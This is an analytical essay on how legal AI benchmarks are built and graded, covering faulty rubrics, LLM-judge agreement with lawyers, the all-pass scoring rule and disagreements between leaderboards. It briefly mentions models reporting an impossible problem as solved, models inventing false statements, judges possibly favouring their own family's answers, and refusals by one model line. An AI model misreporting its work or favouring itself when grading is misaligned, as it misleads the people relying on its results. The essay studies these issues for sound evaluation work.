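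Another approach is to measure difficulty from the structure of the task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) scored 1,280 engineering problems by features such as whether an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer, and set aside the hardest tenth or so before running any model on them. A legal author could score a task by how many documents the model must combine, how many amendments change the original term, or whether the standard clause would lead to the wrong advice. Such a score can't favour one developer's models by accident. It may still be a poor measure of difficulty, so the author should run several models afterwards to check whether pass rates fall as the score rises, but should not drop individual tasks because of the results.

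### When the model may know better than the rubric

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails raises the share of tasks with faulty rubrics, and this effect grows as models improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft tasks have a faulty rubric that no good answer can satisfy, and the calibration model fails 20% of the other 950. The author keeps 190 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty tasks rises from 5% to 21%. With a stronger model that fails only 5% of the sound tasks, the author keeps about 48 sound tasks and the same 50 faulty ones, so about half of the remaining tasks are faulty.

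Experience with other benchmarks suggests that this is a practical concern. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions, and all twelve got the same 107 wrong. In the three examples it reproduces, the models all gave the same answer, which differs from the answer key. One of these questions refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and in another the correct option is garbled. No doctor has reviewed the 107 questions, so it isn't known how many are faulty. Kelly and colleagues reviewed their own questions. After removing those that too many people got wrong, they had 251 groups of questions, and they dropped 115 of these because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. A person can typically answer one of their questions in a minute or two, whereas legal assignments with dozens of criteria offer many more opportunities for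 mistakes.

A good answer can also fail a legal rubric because the rubric's author didn't think of it, and a rule that keeps tasks models fail will then keep that task. Strong models sometimes outdo the author. Attorneys in the Thomson Reuters test often preferred the software's answer to the expert's, and AI answers have also beaten law professors' own.

Using more senior authors and giving them more time helps to some extent. A partner who spends a week on a matter can probably still produce a better analysis than a model that works on it for 40 minutes. An author who plants the issues in the file knows what there is to find, but still has to judge whether the client should walk away from the deal. On questions like that, a senior lawyer may be no more likely to be right than a strong model.

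Authors can at least find out whether other lawyers would pass. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question and kept it only if at least three got it right. On the questions in the final exam, these people were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the same answers decided which questions stayed, so lucky answers inflate it, just as luck biases a model's score on the run used to select tasks. On all the candidate questions, they were right 80.3% of the time. Having four lawyers attempt every week-long assignment would be far too expensive, but authors could afford to have one or two attempt a sample of the tasks that every model failed.

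For the remaining failures, a lawyer who didn't write the rubric could compare the models' answers with it, starting with criteria where models from different developers give the same answer and the author gives another. The models may still be wrong, since they could have learned the same mistake from the same sources, so the reviewer should check the statute or the contract before seeing the author's answer. If the author was wrong, correcting the rubric will make the task look easier, and a team that set out to build a hard benchmark has to accept that.

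## How far graders agree, and what their errors hide

A grader that misapplies a correct rubric will still give wrong scores. The leading models on legal benchmarks often differ by a percentage point or two, so a grader that is correct on 90% of its judgments may still be too unreliable to rank them.

### How a judge decides one criterion

The judge for *LexRubric* is Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. It reads the question, the answer and one criterion, then returns a short explanation with "true" or "false". A program adds up the points. The instructions tell the judge to be strict and return "false" if the answer is too general or matches the criterion only after several steps of inference. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer contains the fault. The prompt explains this at length with examples because it is easy to get backwards.

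Some verdicts are close calls. In one question, a user asks whether two men who produced and mailed counterfeit cigarettes are guilty of illegally making trademark labels. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that the men may be suspected of another offence, such as selling counterfeit goods. The answer said their conduct better fitted that kind of offence. The judge failed the answer on this criterion because it did not directly say the men might be suspected of the offence, but a lawyer could reasonably have passed it.

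Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a cheaper procedure for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a judge can receive several criteria at once. The prompt instructs the judge not to let its verdict on one criterion influence the others, and to ignore any request in the memo for a different verdict.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two graders is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which they give the same verdict. But two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they hand out their few fails at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

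κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a criterion. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders each pass 95% of the criteria and agree on 90%. By chance, both would pass a criterion 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. With 100 criteria, each grader fails the memo on five and they disagree on ten, so they never fail it on the same criterion.

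| Each grader passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Kappa is also hard to interpret without the pass rate. A kappa of 0.6 requires 80% agreement if each grader passes half the criteria, but 96.2% if each passes 95%. A benchmark should therefore publish the pass rate alongside kappa, and preferably also the number of failures that both graders found.

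### What wrong verdicts do to a gap

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of the criteria that an answer does not meet, and wrongly fails a share *g* of those it does. If a model truly meets a share *p* of the criteria, its recorded pass rate is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

The recorded gap between two models is then

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − f − g)

so the judge's errors shrink the true gap by the factor 1 − f − g. If f is 20% and g is 5%, models that truly meet 96% and 92% of the criteria score 92% and 89%. The gap falls from four points to three. Because the gap is smaller and the scores are further from 100%, where chance variation is greater, separating the two models with the same confidence takes about 2.7 times as many criteria.

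The better model's recorded failures are also misleading. Out of 100 criteria, the model actually fails four. The judge catches about three of those failures and wrongly fails the model on about five criteria that it met. More than half of the failures a developer would use to decide what to fix are therefore the judge's mistakes.

All this assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both models. If it doesn't, two equally good models can get different scores. Suppose both meet 94% of the criteria, and g is 5% for both, but the judge wrongly passes 20% of the first model's unmet criteria and 40% of the second's. They score 90.5% and 91.7%. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the gap between the first and fifth models on Vals AI's leaderboard. On benchmarks that require every criterion to pass, errors also compound across a task's criteria.

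### How well LLM judges match experts

Akyürek and colleagues tested possible judges for PRBench on 101 tasks. Two experts and three models marked every criterion for answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The models' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a second measure, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, the experts agreed with each other slightly more than any model agreed with them. The two best models were about as close to an expert as another expert was, and the team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

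For *LexRubric*, three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with them on 79.36% of the verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.589. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the verdicts were probably split fairly evenly between "true" and "false". With an even split, kappa equals 1 − f − g, where f and g are the judge's two error rates. If the experts were always right, the judge would preserve only about 59% of a real gap between models. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the disagreements must be the experts' mistakes. Each expert earned about $74 for grading 300 answers, or roughly 5,700 verdicts at the benchmark's average of 19 criteria, so they may have worked fast.

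Many errors cancel out across thousands of verdicts. The judge and the experts ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order. But the six models' scores on the full benchmark ranged from 56% to 75%, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than the strongest ones.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared lawyers' grades with those of an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 longer German solutions to exam-style cases. People wrote 15 of them alone and 15 with AI help, and LLMs wrote the rest. Three lawyers graded each solution without knowing its source, using the same 100-point rubric as the judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the lawyers' averages, and agreement on whether a solution passed had a kappa of 0.60. The judge was off by 10.8 points on average, but the highest and lowest of the three human scores were 23.9 points apart.

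The judge did less well on LLM-written solutions, which matter most for a benchmark of models. On these, the correlation fell to 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the judge came as close to the task author's score as each of the five reviewers did, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. It matched or beat three of the five on human-written solutions, but none on LLM-written ones. These results are very uncertain, with only five reviewers and 15 LLM-written solutions, but the same drop appeared with all six judges they tried, so a judge that grades students' work well may be less reliable on models' work.

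### Can a judge grade a model stronger than itself?

A judge can check whether the Crestview memo gives the total exposure as $27.7 million without being able to write the memo, because the rubric supplies the answer. That is why o4-mini could grade GPT-5 about as well as an expert did. In *LexRubric*, the 27-billion-parameter judge also put 99% of model pairs in the same order as GPT-5 did as a judge.

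This advantage disappears when the criterion leaves out something the judge needs to know, such as whether a cited case exists. It probably also shrinks as the graded models improve. A weak model fails a criterion by leaving out the deadline, which any judge can see, while a strong model is more likely to give a deadline that is correct for a different contract. A judge tested on weak models' answers may therefore miss more of the strong models' failures than the test suggests.

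*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs that scored higher on a law exam did not align more closely with human examiners when grading. Eight LLMs and 42 people answered three essay questions from a mock Thai bar exam, and the examiners didn't know that any candidate was a model. Those eight and 18 other LLMs then graded 15 of the answers, as did three examiners. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score of the eight, 8 out of 30, but aligned most strongly with the majority of the examiners. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 and aligned less strongly.

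However, the study measures alignment by how much more closely a judge follows two of the examiners than the third, so a judge that agrees well with all three gets a low value. The three best examinees (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) are also the three best judges when ranked by average correlation with the three examiners. With eight models and 15 answers, neither result is firm. A model's exam score is at best a rough guide to how well it grades, and developers should test a judge on the grading itself.

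Some smaller models had trouble with the Thai grading scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also agreed least with the experts on PRBench, gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 out of 10. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks when the conclusion was right, even where it noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. Criteria that are either met or not met avoid the clustering of scores. They also reduce the second problem, since the conclusion and the reasoning can have separate criteria.

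### Does it favour its own family or longer answers?

A grader can agree with experts overall and still favour one model. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their kappa can't show whether the grader, o4-mini, was more lenient with GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model.

*LexRubric* allows a rough check because four models judged the same answers. The table shows Kimi K2.6's lead over Qwen3.6-Max-Preview under each judge.

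| Judge | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Kimi's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.21% | 75.12% | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.17% | 73.57% | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 72.29% | 71.85% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.84% | 66.40% | 1.44 |

Kimi K2.6 was the strictest judge, even of its own answers, but it gave those answers a larger lead than the other judges did. That is consistent with a slight preference for its own work, though one pair of models is weak evidence. GLM-5.1 showed no such preference. It put its own answers 0.6 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, a smaller lead than the 0.8 points the Qwen judge gave them. A bias of about one point would hardly affect a ranking of all 18 models, but it could change which of the top two comes first.

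The rubric verdicts on Harvey's benchmark show no obvious favouritism towards models from the judges' own developers. Vals AI uses judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet neither company has a model among the top five by criterion pass rate. Artificial Analysis uses judges from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and found minimal self-preference when it checked for it. The three models with the highest criterion pass rates on its leaderboard are from Meta, which has no judge on the panel.

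The separate check for hallucinations needs more scrutiny. One stage lists false statements about the documents, and another tries to dismiss each one. Artificial Analysis chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to run this check after comparing it with other models. Among the leaderboard's top 15 results, OpenAI's models average 0.03 to 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and all the others average 0.36 to 1.68. OpenAI's models may invent less, or GPT-6 Sol may overlook the kinds of mistake that OpenAI's models make. The reported test for self-preference concerns the three rubric judges, not the hallucination checker. This affects which model wins, because GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Wonder Full even though it meets fewer criteria. Rechecking a sample of both models' memos with another developer's model and some lawyers would show whether the difference in hallucinations is real.

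Length bias is harder to detect, because a longer memo can fairly meet more criteria. The judge is biased only if it gives a better verdict for extra words that add nothing relevant. On PRBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the best models, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude on the finance questions with much shorter answers. Nagl and colleagues found German solutions of over 2,000 words to which the judge gave at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth. These results show that length alone doesn't guarantee a high score, but neither rules out a small bias. A direct test would pad some memos with repetition and have the judge grade both versions.

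### One, two or three judges

The two public leaderboards for Harvey's private tasks use different judges, and Artificial Analysis has changed its own since July 2026.

| Set-up | Judges | Headline score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One judge's all-pass rate |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of three all-pass rates, with no credit for tasks with a material hallucination |
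| Vals AI, version 1.1 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of two all-pass rates |

Vals AI describes its use of two judges as Harvey's own protocol, while Artificial Analysis says Harvey uses a single judge. Artificial Analysis says in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) that it tested the original single judge against a panel of leading models. Such a test can reveal one model's quirks but not mistakes that all the models share. Neither company's description of its method gives a kappa for agreement between the judges and lawyers.

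How a benchmark combines judges' verdicts can change its scores. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, but now averages their pass rates. When two judges each pass 95% of the criteria and never fail the same one, the old rule gives a score of 90% and the new one gives 95%.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism and some of the randomness, but it doesn't restore a gap between models that every judge shrinks. A majority vote can partly restore it. If three judges each wrongly pass 20% of unmet criteria (f) and wrongly fail 5% of met ones (g), and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers these rates to 10.4% and 0.7%. The factor 1 − f − g then rises from 0.75 to 0.89. LLM judges probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

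Some grading errors occur because the judge cannot see all the relevant material. Vals AI found that its judges could not see insertions and deletions in marked-up Word contracts, so they could not properly grade a criterion about a particular edit. It fixed the software without changing the rubric. Artificial Analysis gives its judges the full task instructions, but Harvey's judge sees only the task title. It also treats a document with a slightly wrong filename as missing, which can fail good legal work for a clerical mistake.

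### Error or legitimate difference?

When two experts disagree about a criterion, one of them may have missed something, or both may have a defensible view. The Thai study contains a clear case in which both views were defensible. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several graders and for numerical marks. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for three leading LLM judges. On two of the three questions, however, both groups reached 0.75, and nearly all of the difference came from three answers to the remaining question.

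Those three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code. The grading rules give 0 to 1 point for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't make clear which range applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The three leading LLM judges all mentioned the missing section in their explanations but still gave fairly high marks. Of the 26 LLMs, 22 gave marks at or near the majority's, and none consistently graded like the strict examiner.

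The LLMs' high agreement therefore shows that they are consistent, but they could still be wrong. A developer who picks the judge that best matches the examiners' average will almost certainly pick one that takes the majority view. Averaging the experts' marks doesn't resolve the dispute either. One of the three answers got 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, a mark no examiner gave.

A rubric of separate criteria would have hidden this disagreement. The examiners would probably all have agreed that the answers failed a criterion requiring the citation, and the weight the rubric's author gave that criterion would then have determined whether the omission ruined the answer. A high kappa shows that graders apply a rubric in the same way, but not that other lawyers would have written the same rubric.

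An evaluator can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking both graders to point to the passage they based their verdict on. If one grader overlooked a deadline in the Crestview memo's appendix, showing that grader the appendix should resolve the disagreement. If both read the same paragraph and still disagree about whether the risk is high, the criterion or the instruction needs rewriting.

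### Checking a judge on nearly perfect memos

Lawyers can estimate g by rereading the criteria that the judge failed and a sample of those it passed. Estimating f is harder for strong models because they leave few criteria unmet. A model that meets 96% of 500 randomly chosen criteria leaves only 20 unmet. If the judge wrongly passes four of these, the estimate of f is 20%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

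Evaluators can create more failures by editing memos, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* did to study overlap between criteria. A lawyer takes a memo that meets a criterion and changes $27.7 million to $26.7 million, or replaces the deadline with one from another contract. The judge should then fail the memo on that criterion. Two hundred edits would reduce the standard error to about 3 points. The edits should resemble the mistakes that strong models make, because a judge that detects a missing paragraph may still miss a wrong date. Evaluators should also edit memos from several developers' models, since a judge that misses more errors in one developer's memos will give that developer an undeserved lead.

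## Scoring whole tasks: the all-pass rule

A memo that meets 56 of the 57 Crestview criteria scores zero on Harvey's benchmark, the same as a blank page. Under this all-pass rule, a single faulty criterion or wrong verdict can distort a task's score much more than it would if each criterion earned separate credit.

### The case for giving no partial credit

Harvey's argument for the rule rests on the deal report that finds only eight of ten risks and is therefore incomplete. A missed risk, Grupen and colleagues point out, could force the team to redo the analysis before closing or come to light after the deal has closed. They add that lawyers review high-stakes work this way in practice. The step from there to the scoring rule needs four premises:

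- Missing one risk can spoil a whole report.
- Missing any one criterion is as serious as missing a risk.
- An incomplete report is worth nothing.
- A report that meets every criterion is complete.

The premise about missing a risk is hard to dispute, because a buyer that never learns about the Pinnacle licence may pay too much for Crestview.

The all-pass rule, however, treats every criterion alike, regardless of the risk involved. Besides facts and dollar amounts, the benchmark's criteria cover severity ratings, citations and formatting choices, so a memo fails for a disputed severity rating just as it does for a missing licence. Most failures are probably more serious than a disputed rating. In Geng and Liu's runs without their added tools, document form accounted for only 8% or 9% of the failed criteria. But nobody knows how many tasks fail on such minor points alone.

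Whether an incomplete report is worthless depends on how hard the gap is to find. The Crestview instruction is to produce a draft ready for review, so a partner will read it before the client does. The partner will notice a missing heading at once and can fix it in a minute. But someone has to go through the files again to discover that the memo skipped a contract, and that is the work the firm wanted to hand over. The argument that an incomplete report is worthless is therefore strong for missing issues but weak for faults visible on the page.

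Harvey gives partial credit when it trains models. In its preview of Tenet, a legal model built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, Harvey describes a reward with three parts: the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect result. This is compatible with the all-pass rule because training has different needs. The model tries each task eight times and learns from the differences between the tries. If it had a 5% chance of a perfect result, all eight tries would fail 66% of the time, and in those cases a reward for perfection alone would teach it nothing. But the reward also gives some imperfect memos higher scores than others, and a benchmark could use the same information to compare models.

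The all-pass rule is too strict about some faults, but it can also pass a bad memo. Without a separate check for false statements, a memo can meet all 57 criteria and still invent a termination right in a contract the rubric doesn't ask about. Artificial Analysis added such a check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly influence which outputs lawyers prefer.

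A small experiment could test the argument. Partners who haven't seen the rubric would read memos that miss no criteria, one criterion or three, then say whether they would use each memo and how long the corrections would take. Thomson Reuters already asks attorneys for a similar judgment. According to Alexander, they rate correctness, completeness and readability, then judge whether the work as a whole is fit for professional use. If partners said they would use most of the memos that miss one criterion, the all-pass rate would understate how much useful work a model does.

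### What 60 criteria do to a score

The average task in Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria. If a model meets each one with probability *p*, and missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another, the chance that it meets all 60 is *p* multiplied by itself 60 times:

all-pass rate = p⁶⁰

| Criterion pass rate | Average number of criteria missed per task | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0 | 0.2% |
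| 95% | 3.0 | 4.6% |
| 97% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |

Improving the pass rate on individual criteria raises the all-pass rate much more when the pass rate is already high. Going from 90% to 95% adds about four points to the all-pass rate, while going from 97% to 99% adds 39. Weaker models therefore all score near zero. When Artificial Analysis published its first results in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks, although most models met a majority of the criteria.

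Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria on Vals AI's leaderboard of November 19, 2026. At that rate, the formula predicts that it would pass every criterion on 10.4% of tasks. The actual all-pass rate was 27.1%, because Argon's failures were concentrated in some memos, which left more memos with no failures.

Failures cluster partly because of how lawyers divide an issue into criteria. A model that never opens the Pinnacle contract misses the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommendation, and probably gets the total exposure wrong too. If failures were fully clustered, a model would get each of Crestview's nine issues either completely right or completely wrong. With a 96.3% chance of getting each issue right, it would write a perfect memo 71% of the time. Argon's 27.1% matches the formula's result for about 35 independent criteria, so its failures are only moderately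 clustered.

Differences in rubric length have a similar effect. Harvey says the largest tasks of this type have hundreds of criteria. Suppose half the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half had 100, which still averages 60. A model that met each criterion independently with probability 96.3% would pass 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or 25% overall. Differences in length could therefore explain much of the gap between 10% and 27%, even if one mistake did not make another more likely.

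The results by area of law also suggest that tasks differ in this way. Averaged over all the models on Vals AI's board, criterion pass rates are highest in intellectual property and corporate mergers, at 94.8%. But models complete the largest share of tasks in energy law, at 30.5%. There are only five tasks per area, so a couple of short rubrics could put energy law first.

Clustering can also change which model ranks higher. Meta's Wonder Full meets 96.1% of the criteria and Muse Ember 95.6%, yet Muse Ember passes 30 tasks and Wonder Full 28. A difference of two tasks may well be due to chance. If it is real, a firm that chose Muse Ember would get slightly more memos that need no correction, but its other memos would need more work on average.

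### Does the rule separate strong models?

Under the all-pass rule, the best model fails almost three quarters of the tasks, so scores won't reach the ceiling soon. They may still not separate today's leading models.

With 120 tasks, a score of 27.1% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the fifth model, Wonder Full, is less than four points behind the first. The saturation index for the top five models is 0.96, which is very high, under the default settings of Akhtar and colleagues. It falls to 0.64, just short of the high range, when calculated with the usual standard error. Because the scores are so far below 100%, these values indicate stagnation.

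A simple test that treats each model's score as an independent sample separates Argon only from models in twelfth place or below. GPT-6.2 Astra, in twelfth place, is 10.8 points behind, or 2.05 standard errors. The two models tied for tenth are 9.6 points behind, or 1.8 standard errors, which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. At their current scores, separating the first and fifth models with this test would take about 1,030 tasks.

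A paired test, like the question-by-question comparison in *Legal Research Bench*, can do better. Argon passes about 32 tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which is tied for tenth place, passes 21. If both pass 15 of the same tasks, Argon alone passes 17 and Carbon alone passes six. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time, so Argon is probably better. If both pass only ten of the same tasks, the split is 22 to 11, and the probability rises to 8%.

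However, pairing can't separate the top five models. Argon leads Wonder Full by four or five tasks. Even if Argon passed every task that Wonder Full passed and five more, a five-to-nothing split would occur by chance 6% of the time. The lead would have to be at least six tasks to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The all-pass rule spreads strong models' scores further apart than the criterion pass rate does, but it also makes them much noisier, so it can be worse at separating the models. Suppose each task has 60 criteria, and two models truly meet 97% and 96% of them, all independently. Their all-pass rates would be 16.1% and 8.6%, a gap of more than seven points instead of one. Yet on 120 tasks, the all-pass rates would typically be only 1.8 standard errors apart, while the criterion pass rates would be 3.3 apart. The all-pass rule would need more than three times as many tasks to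 separate the models equally well.

The all-pass rule gives the same zero to a memo that misses one criterion and a memo that misses twenty. Partial credit records the difference, which helps it separate models. Verdicts on the same memo tend to be correlated, so 60 of them provide less evidence than 60 independent verdicts would. This reduces the advantage of partial credit but is unlikely to remove it. The saturation index doesn't reflect this advantage because its formula treats any score as a share of tasks passed, which overstates the noise in partial-credit scores. The index of 0.94 for the weighted scores on *Legal Research Bench* therefore probably makes those models look harder to separate than they are.

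A larger set of tasks would make either score more precise. The public part of Harvey's benchmark now has 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor's leaderboard, *Harvey LAB*. Mercor also helped Harvey build training data. With that many tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of only about one percentage point, but developers can train on the tasks because they are public.

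### One wrong verdict can fail a task

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, which would be excellent by the standards of the published comparisons with experts. If its errors are independent, a model that writes perfect memos would pass only 55% of tasks with 60 criteria, because the judge would wrongly fail at least one criterion in each of the others. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same model would still pass only 74%.

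Argon fails 3.7% of all criteria on the leaderboard, so the judges can't be wrongly failing much more than that. Even a wrongful-failure rate of 1%, well below that limit, would mean that more than a quarter of Argon's recorded failures are the judges' mistakes.

If the same judge also wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria, a memo with exactly one real fault passes the task 11% of the time. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because almost half of the perfect memos fail while a few of the faulty ones pass. The scores therefore greatly understate how many more perfect memos a better model writes.

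Averaging the all-pass rates of two judges, as Vals AI does, doesn't raise the ceiling, because each judge's mistakes have already caused tasks to fail. Settling disagreements on individual criteria before deciding whether a task passes would help more. During Tenet's training, Harvey has its judge grade answers again when their scores are nearly tied. A benchmark could likewise regrade tasks that fail on one or two criteria, and lawyers could check the result. Argon received about 270 failing verdicts in the whole private set, which a few lawyers could read in a week. They would also need to recheck some of the memos that passed, because reviewing only failures could only raise scores.

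A faulty criterion does more damage than an unreliable judge because every model fails it every time. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private tasks. They were only about 0.2% of the criteria there, so they would have lowered a criterion pass rate by about a quarter of a point. But if each made a different task impossible to pass, and Argon would otherwise have passed 27% of those tasks, as it does overall, Argon would have lost four or five tasks, as many as now separate it from fifth place.

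Faults in the software or task files can also turn good legal work into a zero for the whole task. For version 1.1, Vals AI stopped runs from failing when a model's working memory filled up, and began sending a reminder to models that stopped without marking the task finished. It also fixed file paths so that documents the models had saved reached the judges. Harvey replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Vals AI then reran every model from scratch, and the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

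### Why the leaderboards disagree

The early results were fairly consistent. In June, Harvey (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed 13.3% of the tasks, the highest score at that point. Artificial Analysis measured 14.2% in July, and Mercor's ranking from late August shows 14.4%. Harvey and Artificial Analysis used different software and judges, and Mercor's ranking covers public tasks.

The results for Claude Opus 5 differ more. Harvey (2026) reported 11.7% in early testing, behind Fable 5, while Mercor ranks it first at 17.8%. Harvey's scores correspond to 16 passes out of 120 tasks for Fable 5 and 14 for Opus 5, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

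By November, the two leaderboards for the private tasks ranked several models very differently. The table shows all-pass rates for the models that appear on both, using the highest-effort result Artificial Analysis lists for each model. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
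| Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The four OpenAI models have few recorded hallucinations and score about the same on the Artificial Analysis and Vals AI leaderboards. Wonder, Wonder Full, Qwen 4 Max and Grok 4.7 have many more, and they score about half as high on Artificial Analysis as on Vals AI. The hallucination rule therefore probably causes most of the reordering. The accuracy of the new order depends on the hallucination checker, which is itself an OpenAI model.

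Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. It has many hallucinations, yet it scores slightly higher under the stricter rule. At Vals AI it ranks 37th of 44 models, which is surprising for the newest model in a line that led the benchmark in the summer. If its score had halved like the others', it would have passed about 14% of the tasks there, or 17, but it passed six.

The model's rank exaggerates how far behind it is. With so few passes, a simple statistical test can't reliably separate it from the model in 24th place, which passed 14 tasks. Its criterion pass rate on Artificial Analysis is 91.0%, and the all-pass rule turns a deficit of a few points in that rate into a very low score. Still, chance doesn't explain the gap between it and the leading models on Vals AI.

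Refusals are one possible cause. Anthropic's Fable models decline some requests, and evaluators can have another Claude model take over when that happens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an analysis of independent tests of Fable 5, found that the model's standing dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures.

The documented effect of refusals on legal work is small. Artificial Analysis reports that another model had to take over from Fable 5 on only one of the 120 tasks. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting every task that needed a substitute as a failure lowers the score on Harvey's benchmark from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task. Refusals would have to be far more common in Fable 5.2 to explain its ranking, and neither leaderboard reports that they are.

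The software around the model is another possibility. Vals AI uses Harvey's tools, including ready-made instructions for producing Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. When Artificial Analysis launched its version, it used its own harness and left those instructions out. Such differences can help one model and hurt another. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work, Harvey found that its own harness raised Fable 5's score on corporate law tasks by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%, compared with Mercor's published results.

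This doesn't establish why Fable 5.2 does badly at Vals AI, and neither leaderboard includes an explanation. The two companies could narrow down the cause by exchanging memos and having their own judges grade the ones they receive. If Artificial Analysis' judges also failed Fable 5.2's memos from Vals AI, the cause would be how the model worked in Vals AI's harness. If they passed the memos, the cause would be the grading.

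### Other ways to score a whole task

A benchmark can treat some mistakes as fatal without treating them all that way. One method is to count the issues that a memo gets completely right. Suppose two Crestview memos each meet 54 of the 57 criteria. One misses three criteria on the same contract, and the other misses one criterion on each of three contracts. Both pass 94.7% of the criteria and fail the all-pass test, but the first solves eight of the nine issues and the second solves six. This score matches Harvey's own example about risks better than the all-pass rule does, and Harvey already counts solved issues when it trains Tenet. Under this score, though, a wrong severity rating still counts as a failure on the whole issue.

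Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which measures how often a model misses at most one or at most two criteria. A firm can use it to estimate how many memos need only a small correction, and it is much less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of met criteria, a perfect memo with 60 criteria has a 55% chance of passing them all, an 88% chance of missing at most one, and a 98% chance of missing at most two. However, a near pass can still include a serious error, such as missing the Pinnacle licence.

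Weighted partial credit uses the most information, so it should separate close models with fewer tasks. But unless the penalty for a fatal error is large enough, a memo can offset it with points on minor matters, as the supplier's consent example showed.

An essential-criteria gate addresses that problem. Before seeing any answers, lawyers mark the criteria that a memo must meet to be usable. A memo scores zero if it misses any of these or contains a material false statement. Otherwise, it earns partial credit for the remaining criteria. With 20 essential criteria instead of 60, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of met criteria as missed would pass 82% of perfect memos instead of 55%. Lawyers would also have far fewer verdicts to check that could zero a memo on their own.

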